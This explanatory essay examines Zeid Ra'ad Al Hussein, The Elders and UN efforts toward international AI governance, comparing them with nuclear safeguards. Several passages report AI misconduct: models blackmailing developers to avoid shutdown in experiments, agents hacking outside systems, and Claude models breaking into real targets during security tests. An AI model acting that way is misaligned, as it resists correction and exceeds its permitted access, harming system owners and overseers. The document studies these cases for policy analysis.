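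The July 2026 declaration came from outside The Elders. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War started the assembly behind it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). The Vatican hosted the assembly. More than 200 people took part from 14 to 16 July, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counted 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations among them. The Elders named Santos and Denis Mukwege, both Nobel peace laureates, as the members who signed.

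The participants were much more specific than The Elders about how AI could lead to war. AI in nuclear command systems replaces human judgement in a crisis or leaves less time for it. AI also helps attackers break into critical infrastructure, and false information spread with AI erodes the trust that states need to negotiate. The participants asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and wanted a person always to make the final decision to launch.

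They also addressed loss of control, writing that nobody should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people doing the work, unless someone can monitor the process and stop it. Two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace their ability to understand or control the results. The industry warnings that The Elders relied on in 2023 amounted to little more than a sentence. The 2026 warning describes a specific mechanism, and its signatories are well placed to know how close it is.

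### The UN's current rights chief adopts the claim

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk opened a session of the Human Rights Council with a speech mostly about wars and repression. In a passage on technology he said that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", a concern he shared with people in the industry. He said that an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful" (Türk 2026, transcript in *HRC63*). He called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety before it was too late, for independent verification, and for the countries that host AI companies to agree on red lines.

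In February he had described the problem in more familiar terms, telling UN News (2026) that companies should assess the effects of AI tools on human rights before selling them, much as drug makers test medicines. The September speech goes well beyond anything OHCHR published about AI in 2018 or 2021, and brings the office close to the position Zeid had signed on to more than three years earlier.

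Farge noted in the Reuters report *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* that Türk did not explain how AI might endanger humanity. His spokeswoman spoke of disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, which would be very serious but far less so than extinction. A week later, Türk wrote in an open letter of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). This use of "existential" is too loose to distinguish the end of humanity from the loss of a job.

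His examples of AI behaviour were more concrete. His mention of blackmail probably refers to experiments Anthropic reported in 2025, in which researchers put models in invented office scenarios and told them they would be replaced. The escapes involved real systems. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Türk's spokeswoman said this suggested that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the safeguards.

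In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

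These incidents make loss of control considerably more believable than it was in 2023, because the models did damage that nobody had asked for. But they did it while carrying out, badly and without restraint, tasks people had set them, and Anthropic's four cases do not show a model seeking power or resisting shutdown. The claim that AI threatens everyone still depends on a forecast of how capable later systems will be and whether safeguards will keep up.

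### Existential risk and present abuses

Many researchers who study the harm AI already does think that talk of extinction makes that harm harder to stop. The best known are Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote an influential critique of large language models in 2021. In March 2023 they and a co-author published a reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause. They argued that its focus on imagined future minds drew attention away from the ongoing exploitation of workers, taking of people's data and concentration of power in a few companies. Their criticism applies fairly directly to Zeid, who signed a letter with the same institute a year later.

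The objection also questions companies' motives for warning of extinction. Such warnings make their products sound enormously powerful and direct lawmakers to future systems instead of the ones on sale. There are some grounds for suspicion. DW reported in 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for regulation and then threatened to leave Europe over the EU's planned rules. He soon backed down.

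The Elders have responded that governments should address both present harms and existential risks. Robinson told The National that long-view leadership did not mean neglecting today's challenges, and the definition in the open letter also covers current concerns. *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, also treated the two kinds of risk together. It criticised governments and companies for talking about ethics and values while largely ignoring human rights law. On that account, present abuses get too little attention mainly because policymakers are using the wrong standards, rather than because of talk of extinction.

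Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of catastrophic AI risk distracts people from present harms in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about its immediate effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence against the claim that the public will lose interest in present abuses. But we can't infer much from it about governments, which have limited staff and parliamentary time and may well spend them on one problem at the expense of another.

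The two camps also want some of the same things, such as independent testing, reports of serious incidents and legal liability. These measures would help someone wrongly refused a loan and would help catch a dangerous model. The camps conflict more when money is short, or when a government is willing to overlook surveillance by a company it considers essential to winning an AI race.

For a human rights lawyer, another danger of the existential claim is that almost any intrusion looks proportionate if it might prevent the end of humanity. Under the test that Zeid's office applied to surveillance, this could include secret monitoring of researchers or of everyone who rents a large amount of computing power. Zeid spent much of his term arguing with governments that used terrorism to justify intrusive measures. The test's condition of necessity offers some protection, but necessity is difficult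 to prove or disprove for a disaster that has never happened. In 2023 The Elders wrote that AI itself must be used in line with human rights treaties, but they did not explain how to apply those treaties to government measures to control AI.

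## The international governance he and The Elders have called for

In the AI statement that Zeid signed in May 2023, The Elders asked for a treaty and a new international agency. They wanted to draw on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and limits who may have nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They thought the permissive approach governments had taken to the internet would not be suitable for AI, and said no existing agency had the mandate and expertise for the job.

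OpenAI's leaders had already suggested that month that the most advanced AI would probably need something like an IAEA. The Elders were more specific about procedure. They wanted a country or group of countries to ask the International Law Commission, through the UN General Assembly, to draft the treaty. The Commission consists of 34 lawyers elected by the Assembly.

Zeid knew from his work on the International Criminal Court how that route could turn out. In 1992 the General Assembly asked the commission to draft the court's statute. The commission finished in 1994, states adopted a treaty in 1998, and the court came into being in 2002. The process took ten years, which is a long time in AI. The United States, China and Russia also stayed out of the court. The court can still try people from other countries, but an AI agency without the United States and China would have very little to inspect.

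The Elders' requirement that AI comply with human rights treaties relies on binding law, as the reports from Zeid's old office did. This requirement doesn't come from the nuclear model, because IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material and have no say in how a government treats people. An inspector in a data centre might discover that a company is training a very large model, but not that a police force will use it to follow journalists. Courts, privacy regulators and treaty committees would have to deal with such uses.

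### How nuclear safeguards work, and what AI would need

The nuclear system begins with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. The five states that had tested one before 1967 may keep theirs but must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All of these states get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and The Elders similarly want poorer countries to share in AI's benefits.

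An AI treaty would first have to define what states were giving up, which The Elders did not attempt. Negotiators could limit the computing power used to train a model or forbid particular abilities, such as helping someone design a pathogen. The European Union already uses a computing threshold to decide which general-purpose models face its strictest duties. Computing power is fairly easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Abilities matter more, but a company may not know what a model can do until after building it.

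An AI treaty would place the heaviest obligations on the two countries with the most advanced AI, whereas the NPT places them on countries without nuclear weapons.

Next, each state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and accounts for it, down to quantities far smaller than a bomb needs. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. In AI, the closest equivalent to plutonium is the specialised chip. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, the largest models need many thousands of them, and the data centres that hold them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Governments could register chips and declare large training runs, although the same chips can switch from running a hospital's software to training a dangerous model.

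Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they find. They weigh and sample material, seal containers and install cameras. For years they looked mainly at sites that states had declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had also been running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose not to sign it.

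An AI inspector would need a way to confirm what a set of chips had been doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The company would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of it to check that the recorded training produced those weights. Other inspectors would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an unregistered stock. These checks would show how a company had trained a model. Someone would still have to test the model for dangerous abilities, and failing to find any wouldn't prove that it had none.

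As a last step, the IAEA's board of 35 countries can report a state that breaks its agreement to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported Iran in 2006, and sanctions followed. It reported North Korea in 1993, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. This step would be the hardest to copy for AI, because the United States and China both have a veto in the Security Council and could block any penalty against themselves.

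### Objections to the nuclear model

A trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy at almost no cost. Developers already publish capable models for download, and no inspector can take those back. Supporters of an agency can reply that it would monitor chips and training runs, and so act before a dangerous model existed to copy. This argument is strong for the largest models when companies first build them, but it weakens as developers find ways to achieve the same results with less computing power. A limit that covers a few companies today would have to cover many more in a few years. The agency could probably delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but not prevent it permanently.

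Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs, but this difference matters less than it might seem. Treaties bind states, yet the IAEA already inspects privately run reactors because governments have agreed to let it in. AI companies would worry about their secrets, but the IAEA has dealt with a similar problem at uranium enrichment plants whose owners guard their centrifuge designs. Hiring would be harder, because most of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them, on salaries an international agency could not match.

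Rivalry between the United States and China is a much bigger obstacle. Each would fear that the other was cheating and that inspectors would expose its own work. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT, the usual counterexample, during the Cold War, but they were mainly agreeing to keep the bomb from other countries. The IAEA inspects the five recognised nuclear powers only at civilian sites they volunteer, so it has little experience of inspecting the strongest states against their will.

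A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Each accepted intrusive inspections because it could inspect the other. But they didn't reach this agreement until 42 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. The treaty also suggests that an AI agreement would look more like arms control between two governments than like the global agency The Elders had in mind.

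The nuclear system has still worked better than many people expected. In 1963, John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. The NPT deserves some credit, along with American promises to defend allies and the difficulty of making a bomb. AI governance would lose at least the last of these advantages once a capable model leaks.

### What The Elders have asked for since

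By October 2024 The Elders had stopped asking for an agency. Zeid signed their statement of 21 October, which was mostly about the Global Digital Compact. UN member states had adopted this non-binding agreement on digital technology the month before. The Elders urged governments to carry it out, especially by setting up the scientific panel and global dialogue on AI promised in it. They praised the international AI safety summits for bringing the United States and China together. They also welcomed a UN expert body's advice that the UN should play "a connecting role" among national and regional efforts.

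An organisation that connects other people's efforts does not carry out inspections. The statement still called for "enforceable regulation" but did not say who would enforce it, and it mentioned neither the NPT nor the International Law Commission. The Elders had probably decided to support what governments had already agreed to, which was sensible but much less than they had wanted in 2023.

The text also dropped human rights. In the version with signatures on The Elders' website, the words appear only in the job titles of Zeid and Denis Mukwege. The compact commits states to respect human rights law online, so the signatories endorsed that commitment indirectly. The omission is still surprising because two former High Commissioners for Human Rights signed the text.

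The Elders published the next call, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, on 27 March 2026. Only five Elders signed it, along with 11 outsiders who included Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Zeid did not sign, but because so few Elders did, his absence does not indicate that he disagreed.

The signatories rejected as misleading three common reasons for not regulating AI: that it moves too fast, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. They gave little argument against any of them. The third needs a proper answer, because a government that puts competition ahead of safety will not sign a treaty. The signatories wanted governments to regulate companies and to hold a more inclusive global dialogue, with an "essential role" for the UN.

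The signatories raised human rights again, listing "Rule of law and human rights" as one of three areas for urgent action. They blamed AI for mass surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of civil liberties. They did not cite a treaty or say which legal duties governments were breaking, so here they used rights mainly to describe harm. They were firmer about war, saying AI systems were already enabling violations of international law.

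On their current programme page, The Elders say they want governments to work towards "a global norm-setting body". Such a body would write standards but, unlike the IAEA, would not check whether states keep to them. The Elders also support a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. In a text on their website about human control of nuclear weapons, the group's chair points out that no existing nuclear agreement takes account of AI. An agreement covering only that gap would be much easier to define than a general AI treaty.

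*The Elders' AI Principles for Leaders* followed on 21 September 2026, two weeks after Volker Türk's warning about existential risk. This time The Elders accused governments of failing to protect their people from "existential and other threats". They asked the United States and China to start negotiating common safety standards, which addresses rivalry more directly than a request to the International Law Commission would.

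They also wrote that the goal of cooperation "is not to slow progress", although in 2023 they had described the speed of progress as the threat. The new wording may be easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it leaves open what governments should do if safety standards can't keep up.

The Elders cited the limits on nuclear weapons, the ban on chemical weapons and the repair of the ozone layer as evidence that leaders can manage such problems. The chemical weapons treaty may be the best model of the three. It applies the same ban to every member, including the great powers, and its inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants. But its members gave up weapons that most armies no longer wanted, which is hardly true of advanced AI.

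Under the first principle, people must govern AI so that it does not "threaten their human rights or their very existence". This is closer to a value than a legal rule, since it refers to no treaty or duty. Under the accountability principle, leaders should enforce existing law and write new law where it is missing, but the principle does not mention human rights law. Other principles call for leaders to reject weapons that select their own targets, and not to run essential public services on systems that neither the public nor the state can examine.

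The Elders wrote the preamble "as former Heads of State and Government". Zeid has never been either, so the principles are better evidence of the group's position than of his.

### What the UN has set up

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created both bodies promised in the compact, according to *The artificial intelligence we want*, a page by the UN's information centre for western Europe. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who review research on the technology's opportunities and risks and are supposed to give early warning of threats. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every country. The panel is much more like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than the IAEA, because it assesses evidence and has no power to inspect.

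The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In his opening speech (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify their risks. He called human rights "not negotiable" and said that people must make the final decision in high-stakes cases in justice, healthcare and policing. He also proposed a child safety pledge for companies and a global fund to give poorer countries access to AI.

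Guterres asked for an international legal ban only on weapons that kill without human control, and he noted that the Dialogue covers civilian AI. The UN's main forum on AI therefore does not cover the military uses The Elders worry about most, including AI in nuclear command.

The scientific panel presented its first report at the meeting. According to Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, the report contained evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. They see the UN as a leading force for AI governance based on human rights. They are not neutral, since their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had lobbied for such a panel.

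In *Human Rights and AI Governance*, Lampell (2026), a lawyer at the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, made the most practical proposals on human rights. He argued for bans on AI uses that cannot comply with human rights law, and for a right to challenge harmful decisions made with AI. He also proposed an international certificate for safe AI, similar to those for green buildings, that governments would require before buying a system. Lampell treated human rights law as binding and asked states to enforce it now. A group of willing governments could start certifying products without waiting for the United States or China. But a certificate would do little about a company that trained a dangerous model and never tried to sell it to a government.

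None of this is binding yet. According to a United Nations transcript of the second day, the discussions contribute to a summary by the two chairs. The Dialogue meets again in New York in 2027.

The United States has opposed even this much. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which Lampell cites in support of bans. By September 2025 it had reversed its position, and Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the appointment of the panel's members.

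China voted in favour. It had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and that November it organised a meeting on AI governance in Geneva with Pakistan and Zambia, according to Valovaya (2025), in *Director-General's remarks at the Opening of the “Geneva Dialogue”*. China has good reasons to support UN talks, which require little of it and earn it goodwill among developing countries. Letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would be a far bigger concession.

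In September 2026 the leaders of 22 countries and institutions asked UN members to agree on common rules and keep AI under human supervision, according to *Líderes de veintidós países e instituciones piden que la IA sea supervisada* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. The signatories it lists include Canada, Germany, Singapore and the European Commission, but not the United States or China.

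### Zeid's own remarks and his advisory role

No substantial statement on AI governance that Zeid made alone after leaving the UN has been found. He spoke briefly about the subject at a conference in Athens on 27 August 2021, nearly two years before he signed The Elders' first AI statement. His panel discussed whether democracies could survive AI, according to the Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *SNF Nostos Conference Program* (2021).

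Zeid said, "We are now reaching some sort of existential moment", according to *2021 SNF Nostos Conference*, an account by the Greek journalism organisation iMEdD. He added that people had to change "the competitive instinct, the commercial desire for profit" into something that would let the species survive.

Zeid may have meant something broader than an early warning about AI and extinction. The organisers' summary of the panel, in the Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *SNF Nostos Conference*, describes humanity as already at an existential point because of several simultaneous crises, with AI adding to them. He was clearer about causes, blaming competition and profit, as The Elders did five years later in their principles. He did not propose a treaty or an agency in the published quotation.

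He also advised the Carnegie Council's Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative. It ran from 2019 to 2024 and mainly used meetings, articles and podcasts to study how AI reduces or worsens inequality, according to Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative*. Anja Kaspersen, one of its senior fellows, sat on the same panel as Zeid in Athens.

The council lists 46 former advisers, including computer scientists, lawyers and diplomats. One of them, Hilary Sutcliffe, argued in 2023 that companies should immediately recall products such as ChatGPT, but there is no reason to assume the others agreed. The council's profile of Zeid features only one work by him, the transcript of a 2005 event about the Srebrenica massacre.
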